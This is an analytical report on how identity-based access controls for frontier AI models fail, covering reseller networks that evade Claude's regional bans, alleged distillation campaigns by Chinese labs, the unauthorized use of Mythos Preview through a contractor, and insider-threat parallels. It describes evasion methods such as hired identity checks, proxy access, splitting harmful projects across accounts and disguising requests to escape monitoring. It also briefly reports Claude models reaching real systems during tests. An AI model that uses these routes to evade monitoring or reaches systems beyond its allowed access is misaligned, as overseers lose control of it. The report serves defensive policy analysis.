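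Because of the photo check, merchants now also sell accounts that have already passed it. Some recruit people in poorer countries to complete the check. Antipov reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts verified by Indonesians, priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340). The price varied with the subscription plan, so part of it probably paid for the plan. Sellers offered no guarantee against a later ban. A viral Chinese post described a 1,500-kilometre motorbike trip from Bali to Sumatra to recruit villagers for cash, but nobody has independently confirmed any sale connected with the trip.

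Even the lowest advertised price is more than many casual misusers would pay, but a criminal group could easily afford it. The people who lend their faces may lose more than the buyers spend. Qian warns that merchants can reuse their images to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the person pictured to deal with the consequences.

### What the customer receives

Researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, audited 17 resellers of access to AI models and found widespread substitution of one model for another, according to Qian. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions, whereas the real model scored 83.82% through Google's own API. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* identifies the benchmark as MedQA.

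That comparison concerns Gemini, so it can't show how many people who pay for Claude receive something else. But it makes the low prices harder to interpret. If a customer pays 10% of the official price and gets a small Chinese model with a false label, the price isn't evidence of what it costs to get past Anthropic's controls. Some people who think they have evaded the ban may never have reached Claude.

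Customers may not notice that a reseller has substituted a weaker model on easy tasks, where that model does well enough. But someone who wanted Claude for a serious cyberattack would be working on hard problems, where the substitution is easier to detect, and could switch to another reseller.

### What Anthropic can no longer see

A request sent through a transfer station carries the network address of the reseller's server and the details of whoever registered the account, so Anthropic doesn't learn who wrote it. If Anthropic closes the account, the writer can continue through another one and may not notice the change.

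Qian's further claim that the reseller, not the AI company, controls how the model runs for these users seems too strong. The reseller can record, alter or redirect a request, but a request that reaches the real Claude still runs on Anthropic's servers or those of its cloud partners. The reseller defeats measures that depend on knowing the user, but capability-level restrictions remain in place, so Anthropic's classifiers can still block a dangerous answer, whoever asked for it.

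Monitoring works better against some kinds of misuse through resold accounts than others. Anthropic has used Clio, a system that looks for patterns across many conversations, to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Spam is repetitive, so the pattern is still visible when the requests come from many accounts. Qian describes a harder case, in which someone divides a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through different accounts. A reviewer could put the pieces together if they were linked to a known user, but in a reseller's pool of accounts each piece is mixed in with other customers' unrelated requests.

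She points out that a terrorist could use the same services as a Chinese student who wants help with homework. This is a fair warning about identity checks in general, although a terrorist would also have to get past the filters that apply to everyone.

### Sixty attempts

Anthropic has not published the error rate of its identity check. Hypothetically, suppose that the check wrongly admits 5% of false applications and that each attempt is independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of getting at least one account is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

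| Attempts | Chance of at least one account |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

On average, one attempt in 20 succeeds, so an account costs 20 times as much as an attempt. If a forged document and a fresh phone number together cost $5 per attempt, an account costs $100.

For a bulk reseller, $100 per account can be a serious expense. Stocking a pool of 20,000 accounts would take about 400,000 attempts and $2 million, and the reseller would have to keep replacing accounts as Anthropic closed them. If each account brings in $80 a month after other costs, the reseller makes $140 on an account that lasts three months but loses $20 on one that Anthropic closes after a month. Finding bad accounts faster can therefore make the business unprofitable even if the identity check doesn't improve.

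Someone who needs only one account spends much less. Sixty attempts cost $300 and will almost certainly produce one. Neither that price nor a ban the following week makes much difference to someone planning to steal $100,000. If the check were improved so that it wrongly admitted only 1% of attempts, the average cost of an account would rise to $500, and a 95% chance of getting one would take about 300 attempts. The reseller's costs would be five times as high, but the thief would still find an account cheap.

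Real attempts are not fully independent. If the provider recognises a face, document or device that it has already rejected, each new attempt needs new materials and *c* rises. Anthropic allows several attempts within one check because honest people submit blurry photographs and expired documents. These retries do little harm if the check would reject the same forgery each time, but they help a forger if the result varies with chance or lighting conditions.

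The calculation also leaves out the hired villager, who has a genuine document and a matching face and should usually pass at the first attempt. If hiring someone costs $50 and forging costs $100 per success, hiring is cheaper, and a better forgery detector would only push more suppliers towards it. Much fraud seems to involve no advanced technology. In the first half of 2026, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent for companies in various industries, and 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated image, Antipov reports. These figures cover only the attempts Persona caught, so they exclude any hired people who passed.

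Many accounts never face the identity check. Qian mentions reaching Claude from mainland China through a server in Singapore without triggering it. Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026. Some of that use may come from people in China connecting this way, but Singapore also has many technology companies that are entitled to use Claude.

### Copying by rival laboratories

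Bulk access matters most for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted, by Anthropic's account | How Anthropic identified it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
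| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

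The total averages roughly 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The evidence came from similarities between accounts. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and worked in synchronised patterns. Anthropic then compared network addresses and other technical traces, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

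The laboratories bought access through commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House treat such networks as if Chinese laboratories had designed them for copying, when they are part of a much larger public market. Anthropic's mention of unrelated customers supports her objection. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it separated a laboratory's requests from other customers' requests on shared accounts, which leaves the count open to question.

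Yuan notes that Anthropic is the only source for these attributions and figures, and its February account includes no response from the three companies. Metadata that leads to a named researcher would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic has published only descriptions of the evidence. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, since it competes with these laboratories, supports export controls on chips, and argued that the laboratories' rapid progress depended significantly on copying. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a February memo to a congressional committee, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. This gives the general claim some support, though OpenAI is also a competitor.

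Anthropic reported much larger numbers later in the year. By September it had accused seven laboratories based in China of using proxy networks, fake accounts and harvested user exchanges, according to The Hacker News (2026). The harvested exchanges fit what developers had told Qian about the trade in conversation records. A laboratory that buys such records gets Claude's answers without opening an account, so no identity check could stop it.

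According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. They came from just over 3,500 accounts and peaked at nearly three million a day. The accounts averaged about 43,000 exchanges each, more than 60 times the average in February's figures. The ownership rule of September 2025 was expected to shut out companies such as Alibaba, and the photo check had been in use since April.

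Distillers also reached at least one of the newest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case of misuse in the report involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it was a distillation case.

### How far detection worked

Anthropic can fairly reply that a control can be useful without keeping everyone out. Anthropic found the campaigns, named the companies and cut off accounts. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that new measures had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers.

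Most of the measures behind that drop don't depend on knowing who the user is. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026) describes them in detail. Anthropic has restricted how customers can handle the reasoning of its newer models, so attackers can't keep reworking a conversation until it reveals the hidden text. Classifiers block requests that try to extract it and, by Anthropic's figures, wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying get tighter limits, and since 24 September they have also had to pay for blocked requests.

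The measures protect Claude's reasoning better than its skill, much of which a rival can still copy from summaries of that reasoning. In Anthropic's own test, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a benchmark of real software repairs, while a model trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after the activity began. That is fast enough to disrupt a campaign that needs millions of exchanges, but someone who needs only one session would already have finished.

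It is harder to say whether evasion has become more expensive. Users in China complain of sudden bans, and sellers of verified accounts won't guarantee them, so access has clearly become less reliable for some people. WIRED describes transfer stations as a way for start-ups and professionals to get steadier access than their own accounts provide, which suggests that the bans disrupted access and that resellers found a way around them. Qian's prices date from the spring, before the autumn measures, and nobody has published a comparable series since. A customer in China who pays 10% of the official price has not obviously faced a higher price, but may get a substituted model, lose the account or leave private work in a stranger's records.

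Stricter enforcement costs Anthropic money too. Customers who broke its rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). Yuan puts total revenue for the period at about $33 billion, so that share would be worth roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The share doesn't measure sales to China, because it includes every kind of violation worldwide and excludes violators Anthropic never found.

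Anthropic says it has turned away meaningful revenue from distillers, representing trillions of tokens, the units of text it charges for. It has urged other developers to do the same, because a laboratory that can't copy Claude can turn to a less protected model. Less than four hours after Anthropic published its methods in the October post, a Chinese AI blogger was recommending the post to ordinary users as a guide to avoiding a ban.

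## Claude Mythos Preview: an approved list entered through a contractor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. It limited access to organisations it had picked, the members of Project Glasswing, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. This was a stricter approach than in China, where Anthropic tried to keep certain people out of a service that almost anyone else could join. Glasswing was probably the strictest identity-based tier any AI company had offered commercially, yet a handful of outsiders reportedly began using the model on the day of the announcement.

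### Who was on the list

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Although the list was short, members could reach the model in four official ways, through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

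In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

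That is a sensible way to decide who needs the model most, but it does not show how well an organisation can keep outsiders from using it. The most important organisations also tend to have many employees and suppliers. Anthropic said each new member would have to meet its security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list those requirements.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the selection because Anthropic has not published a full list of members. It declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the additions included Samsung and NATO.

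At first the list left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had a strong claim to be on it because it helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services. CISA still had no access two weeks after the launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National Security Agency was already using the model, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly evaluating it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

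It is unclear why CISA had to wait. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, but CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and may have been slow to pursue access. In June, Defense One (2026) cited a report that the agency would get the model soon.

The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *Reps. Whitesides, Houlahan Demand Pentagon Explain Cybersecurity Capability Gap*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, two members of Congress complained that the designation kept the department's agencies and contractors from using advanced security tools. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Mythos Preview anyway.

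### What Bloomberg found

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the breach public on 21 April, relying on documents and one unnamed person. The person said that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April and had used it regularly since. The forum's members look for information about unreleased AI models.

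The group got in partly through a member's job at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The job gave them a way into a computer environment Anthropic had set aside for outside vendors, where they worked out how to find the new model. They also used information from an earlier data breach at another company.

Slashdot's excerpt of the article shows that Bloomberg's source was also the contractor's worker. The source therefore knew firsthand how the group got in, but had a reason to make the episode sound harmless. Some parts of the account are better supported than others.

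| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The group could use Mythos Preview | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| The group got in through a vendor's environment | The source's account; Anthropic said it was investigating a report of this |
| The activity did not spread beyond the vendor or affect Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic said it had found no evidence that it did |
| The group's use began on 7 April | The source's account |
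| The group gave the model harmless tasks and no hacking tasks | The source's account |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The source's account |

Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines implied. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which leaves open whether the report was true. The demonstration makes it hard to doubt that the group had access, but it can't show what the group had done with the model in the previous two weeks.

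According to the source, the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. Its members built simple websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity because they did not want Anthropic to notice them. The claim about other unreleased models may be the most serious, because it would mean the problem went beyond one launch, but the only public evidence for it is the source's word.

### A real worker with real permission

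Several people got in using access granted to one contractor's worker, and they didn't need to fake an identity. The worker was a real person with permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation, so a stricter identity check would have made no difference. The clearest failure was at the third of the five enforcement steps, tying the account to the person.

The published accounts do not explain whether the worker shared a login or entered requests for the others. A physical security key would have helped only if the worker had shared a login.

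The process for deciding who was eligible probably failed too. The worker had permission to evaluate some Anthropic models, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone had approved them to use Mythos Preview. If an existing permission opened the new model automatically, Anthropic had selected its Glasswing members carefully but had not taken the same care with its vendors. A separate permission for each model, like the file permissions in a chip firm's technology control plan, would have kept the group out even if it knew where to find the model.

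The vendor was outside Anthropic's publicly announced programme. Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) says that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models. A count of the approved organisations would therefore have understated how many workplaces could expose the model.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) places the weakness between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's, and calls the breach as much a failure of vendor security as of model governance. That seems fair, but Anthropic decided which models the vendor's workers could access. It could have kept Mythos Preview out of the vendor environment or required the vendor to name each person who needed it.

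Monitoring did not stop the group in the 14 days between its reported first use of the model and Bloomberg's article. Anthropic may have learned of the access somewhat before publication, because Bloomberg asked it for comment, but it has not said that its own systems found the group. The harmless tasks probably helped the group stay hidden, since a request for a simple website would look normal coming from a contractor that evaluates models. Anthropic would have been more likely to notice the group from an unfamiliar device or location than from the content of its requests.

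It is also unclear when the access ended. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Fortune relayed Bloomberg's finding that the group could still use the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Thousands of people behind 50 names

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

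The number of people with access matters even if nearly all of them are careful. Suppose that 50 organisations each give 60 employees access, and that one employee in 1,000 shares it improperly over a year. If those 3,000 people act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 95%. With 200 such organisations, Anthropic should expect about 12 people a year to share access improperly.

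Lindner's explanation does not quite fit this breach, because the group came in through a vendor, not an approved company. Vendors' workers add to the thousands of people he had in mind. The number could also grow greatly, because Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced security tools. If 100,000 organisations had 60 users each, there would be six million users, and at the same rate of sharing, about 6,000 of them would let someone else in each year.

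An approved list can still work at that size if the provider limits what each person can do and quickly notices when someone else starts using an account. But the provider can't rely on knowing everyone on the list, which is much of the appeal of a short one.

### What happened afterwards

Anthropic has not published findings from its investigation, and neither it nor the vendor has described specific changes in response. The security requirements for new Glasswing members may reflect lessons from the breach, but Anthropic did not say so. It also did not say whether its vendors must meet the same requirements.

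However, Anthropic kept the approved list. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* (2026) reports that the company offered Mythos 5 through Glasswing in June.

Outside suppliers were also involved in later security problems, but these differed from the April breach, in which people gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported in July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. An outside company's test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access.

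*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, AI agents took under 12 hours to reach some of Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, says that outside security researchers ran the agents and did not reach model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It adds that Anthropic noticed some of the activity before the researchers reported it and closed off their access the same day. If this is accurate, Anthropic responded much faster than it appears to have in April, though to a different kind of intrusion.

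### Curious users and a quiet intruder

Supporters of the programme can reasonably say that a few curious people using Mythos Preview is very different from releasing it to everyone. The breach also did not undo the work done through Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start. By early June the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. Fortune reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, identified and patched 271 vulnerabilities with the model's help.

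The list also kept the model from most casual misusers and criminals. There is no report that the group sold its access or shared it more widely. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so holding back most attackers for even part of that time was valuable.

This defence is weaker against an intelligence service, which may need only one account. The forum depended on having a member with the right job, whereas a government can recruit such a worker or place one at a contractor. It also has no reason to show a journalist that it has access. Lindner told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China had already done so. He offered no direct evidence, and the forum's success does not prove that anyone else used the same route. But it does show that people with few resources could get in, which makes entry by a more capable intruder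 more plausible.

To find new ways to break into computers, such an intruder would have to ask the model about security at some point, and Anthropic might notice. The forum's members evidently avoided such requests for that reason, which slightly supports the idea that monitoring deters people. But Glasswing members also used the model to look for exploitable flaws, so an intruder's requests from one member's account could blend in with legitimate ones. At the vendor, an attacker might have passed off the same requests as safety tests.

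An intruder trying to avoid notice might not need long to produce working exploits. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning. In two weeks, an intruder could have made many such attempts.

Anthropic's later misuse report describes no hacking with a Mythos-class model. This is mildly reassuring, but the report covers only operations that the company found. A better test would be to compare the vendors' access records since 7 April with the list of approved users and examine any use that did not match. Anthropic has not said whether it did this. The comparison would still miss an approved worker who was secretly working for someone else.

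## Security clearances, disloyal insiders and workers hired under false names

An approved worker who secretly serves someone else can pass any identity check, because the identity is real. Governments try to screen out such people with security clearances, which require an investigation of the applicant's life as well as proof of identity. Clearances would be convenient for an AI company because the government has already investigated the people who hold them.

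### How a US clearance works

A clearance is a government decision that somebody can be trusted with classified information. Applicants must be sponsored by a federal agency or a contractor doing classified work, and must normally be US citizens. They fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

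An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money troubles and past handling of protected information. A large debt or a foreign spouse doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent a problem is and whether the applicant was open about it. The adjudicator is predicting how the applicant will behave, which isn't part of an ordinary identity check.

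Agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. They are replacing this with continuous vetting, in which automated systems keep searching criminal, financial and other records, so an arrest can prompt a review within days. Holders must also report certain foreign travel and contacts.

Someone with a security clearance can see classified information only if whoever controls it also decides that the person needs it for their work, a principle known as need to know. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarines, for example, doesn't need to read about informants in Asia. Requiring separate permission for each model, which might have prevented the Mythos Preview breach, would apply the same principle to AI.

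A clearance mainly strengthens one of the five steps of enforcement, the decision about who is eligible. It also adds monitoring of things like debts and arrests, which an AI provider can't see from a user's requests. It does almost nothing to ensure that the cleared person is the one typing.

According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, about 5.5 million people were eligible for a US clearance in early fiscal 2026, up from 4.6 million in fiscal 2021. This includes people who have passed the vetting but don't currently hold a job that uses it. Another recruitment site's *Security Clearance Guide 2026* gives 3.7 million for the end of fiscal 2023, about 1.26 million of them at Top Secret level. That is too low to fit ClearanceJobs' figures, so the two sites are probably counting different groups. Most holders' work has nothing to do with software security, so an AI company would still have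 to ask what they do.

Reliable figures for the waiting time are even harder to find. The guide estimates 90 to 120 days for a Secret clearance and 180 to 365 days for Top Secret, from start to finish. According to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), more than 100 agencies have had to report data on timeliness and the number of investigations since 2019, but the timeliness data are too unreliable for the intelligence director's office to use in overseeing the process, so the guide's ranges are rough.

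### The FBI check for dangerous pathogens

The closest existing parallel to identity-based access tiers for dangerous AI capabilities is probably the screening of people who work with "select agents and toxins", a government list of germs and poisons that includes the anthrax bacterium. Anyone who wants access needs a security risk assessment from the FBI. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes this as an electronic records check, which makes it much narrower than a clearance investigation.

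A registered laboratory must first state that the applicant has a legitimate need for access. The applicant submits a form and fingerprints, and FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases for specific legal bars to access. According to slides prepared for the NSABB, a US advisory board on biosecurity, these bars come from the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which made it illegal for a "restricted person" to possess a select agent. Restricted persons include people under indictment for, or convicted of, a serious crime, fugitives, unlawful drug users, and nationals (other than US permanent residents) of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. The FBI sends its result to the health or agriculture department, which decides on access.

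This check has two advantages over a clearance as a model for AI. Two analysts looking at the same records should usually reach the same answer, because the grounds for disqualification are mostly matters of fact. It is also open to most foreigners, so a German microbiologist at an American laboratory can pass.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* says the aim is to keep these materials from people "who might intend to misuse them". A records check can identify such people only if their intent has left a record, so laboratories have to watch for other signs of it. Since 2012, federal rules have required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

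### The anthrax letters

A trusted insider may have carried out the attacks that made this vetting urgent. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to three media offices and two US senators. The attacks caused 22 cases of anthrax, including five deaths, according to CIDRAP's *NRC*. In 2010 the Justice Department formally concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

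No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges. Investigators had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) rules out as a suspect.

According to Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger*, the Justice Department said that spores under Ivins's "sole and exclusive control" were the parent material of those in the letters, and that it also had compelling circumstantial evidence against him. In 2011 a committee of scientists reviewed the scientific evidence at the FBI's request. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* reports its finding that this evidence was not enough by itself to show where the anthrax came from. The committee did not consider whether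 Ivins was guilty and did not see classified material, so its review weakens the case against him but does not clear him.

If the department was right, the attacker studied anthrax for the government, so almost any access rule would have admitted him. The anthrax letters came before the law that created the FBI check, so they don't count as a failure of that check. But a search for indictments and fugitives probably wouldn't have stopped a career government scientist with no such record.

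### An executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker

Peter Williams's case is closer to the AI problem because he dealt in the same capability. He worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence company L3Harris. Trenchant finds flaws that software makers don't yet know about and sells tools for exploiting them to the United States and its close allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole at least eight components of these tools between April 2022 and August 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. His contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million.

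Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Zero Day, a security newsletter, later reported that the court had ordered him to pay $11.3 million in restitution. Prosecutors had wanted $35 million, based on Williams's own estimate of what two of the tools were worth.

Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reconstructs the thefts from court papers. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams could copy it onto a portable device. He had "super user" access, which let him see all activity and logs on the network. In October 2024, two and a half years after his first sale, the FBI warned the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams had just become general manager, so he oversaw the internal investigation, and the company fired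 one of his subordinates. In the summer of 2025, he sent the Russian broker another tool a few days before meeting FBI agents to discuss the thefts.

The record doesn't establish that a personal clearance failed. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, an FBI official called Williams's employer a "cleared defense contractor", which describes the company rather than Williams. Williams had once worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic spy agency. Greene reports in *Peter Williams* that the agency would not say whether he still had a clearance. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified, but the judge, as quoted by the Justice Department, found that the theft "necessarily implicates national security".

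Williams was an Australian citizen on a US visa, so a rule limiting access to Americans would have excluded him. But it would also have excluded many of the people who built the tools, because L3Harris had formed Trenchant from two Australian firms.

The investigation Williams oversaw may be the most worrying part of the case for a tier that admits whole organisations. An AI provider that noticed odd use from a customer like Trenchant would normally ask the customer to look into it, and that task could have gone to Williams. A provider that hosts its own model at least keeps a record of every request, which a customer's executive can't control. It should also have a second contact at each organisation. Even so, someone in Williams's position could have given a believable reason for almost any request about exploits.

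### Incident responders who attacked companies

A tier for security professionals also assumes that a person's profession is a fair guide to their intentions. Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for companies that help victims of hacking. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, they attacked several American organisations in 2023 with BlackCat, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang behind BlackCat took 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which would have left each man with around $320,000.

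Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit extortion and received four years each. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. Martino received 70 months in July 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, he had also betrayed five ransomware victims. His employer negotiated with attackers on their behalf, and he told the attackers what the victims were willing to pay. Law enforcement seized $10 million of his assets.

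All three had the kind of job that an access programme for defenders is meant for. If a provider had approved their two employers, they would have got in without forging a document or stealing a password. Their interest in ransomware would have seemed normal, since incident responders have to study it. Martino's leaks to the gang needed no AI model, so a provider would have seen no sign of them.

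A background check can find an earlier conviction, but the department's accounts of the three men mention none. The employer had a better chance of catching them than an AI provider did, because the employer could compare what its negotiators knew with what attackers demanded, or notice that an employee on an ordinary salary had bought a luxury boat.

### North Korean workers in American jobs

Other insiders are hired under false names. North Korea has sent thousands of skilled programmers abroad to get remote jobs at American companies this way. They send much of their pay to the North Korean government, which spends part of it on weapons. US agencies estimated in 2022 that these workers together earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that one worker can earn up to $300,000.

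The scheme usually needs an American helper. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where the helper keeps it running alongside many others in what prosecutors call a laptop farm. A small device connected to the laptop lets the worker abroad see its screen and control it over the internet. The connection appears to the employer to come from the American address, such as a house in New Jersey.

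Of the four cases below, the one involving the most employers is covered in the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* covers the New Jersey case, and its *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* covers the Maryland case. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) gives the prosecutors' figures for the newest case.

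| Americans involved | Employers deceived | Money earned | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | More than 300 companies and government agencies | $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | More than 100 companies | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months; eight others charged were still at large in April 2026 |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, Maryland | At least 13 companies | More than $970,000 | 15 months |
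| Michael Bostelle, Pennsylvania, and Juan Pena Carrillo, Texas | About 70 companies | More than $3 million | Arrested and charged; no verdict when the case became public in October 2026 |

Adding up these figures would be a mistake, because one company may appear in several cases. SecurityWeek reports that a separate indictment in St. Louis alleges a much larger sum, at least $88 million over six years. It also says that some workers stole source code and threatened to release it unless their employers paid.

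On 13 October, the Justice Department (2026) announced its newest charges, against 14 people, as well as searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. Greig notes that the employers in the new case included cybersecurity organisations, which are natural candidates for any list of approved users of hacking tools.

Between January and April 2024, one of the New Jersey helpers' overseas partners used a company laptop to access and steal files from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included military data marked as controlled under the State Department's arms export rules. The Justice Department's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (2025) lists among the employers "a cleared defense contractor", probably the same firm. Nothing in the department's account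 suggests that the worker had a personal clearance. A cleared company can employ people without clearances, and someone can lawfully see arms-export data without one.

Deemed-export rules exist to prevent this kind of disclosure, but they depend on the employer knowing who its employees are, and this employer was wrong about who it had hired. An AI provider that approved the contractor as an organisation would have relied on the same mistaken identification. It could have required the contractor to run background checks on its staff, but a check on a stolen identity returns the victim's clean record.

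Vong, by contrast, used his own name. In January 2023, a partner in Shenyang, China, who was probably North Korean, sent a Virginia company a false résumé in Vong's name for a programming job that required US citizenship. Vong showed his genuine passport and driving licence in a video interview that March. The company put him on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised him to receive an identity card for government buildings and systems. Vong then installed remote-access software on the company's laptop, and the man in Shenyang did the work.

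Someone could have noticed the deception. Vong's résumé claimed a degree and 16 years of experience, and he had neither. Fortune reports that the company took two screenshots of its applicant during hiring, and that the authorities believe they show two different people. The company had not compared the screenshots.

A clearance investigation would very likely have exposed the false degree, but if Vong had passed, it would not have stopped him from handing over the laptop afterwards. Classified work is also protected because people usually do it in guarded buildings, on computers they can't take home. An AI company that accepts a clearance for use from a home office gets the benefit of the investigation but not of these physical protections. A hardware key that someone has to press would make remote use harder, but the person who keeps the computers at a laptop farm can press it.

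### The case for relying on clearances

Most cleared people never betray their employer, as far as anyone knows. The cases here can't show how common betrayal is, because they became public only after investigators found the culprits and, except with Ivins, charged them. Nobody knows how many cases went undiscovered. Several of the offenders may also not have had clearances.

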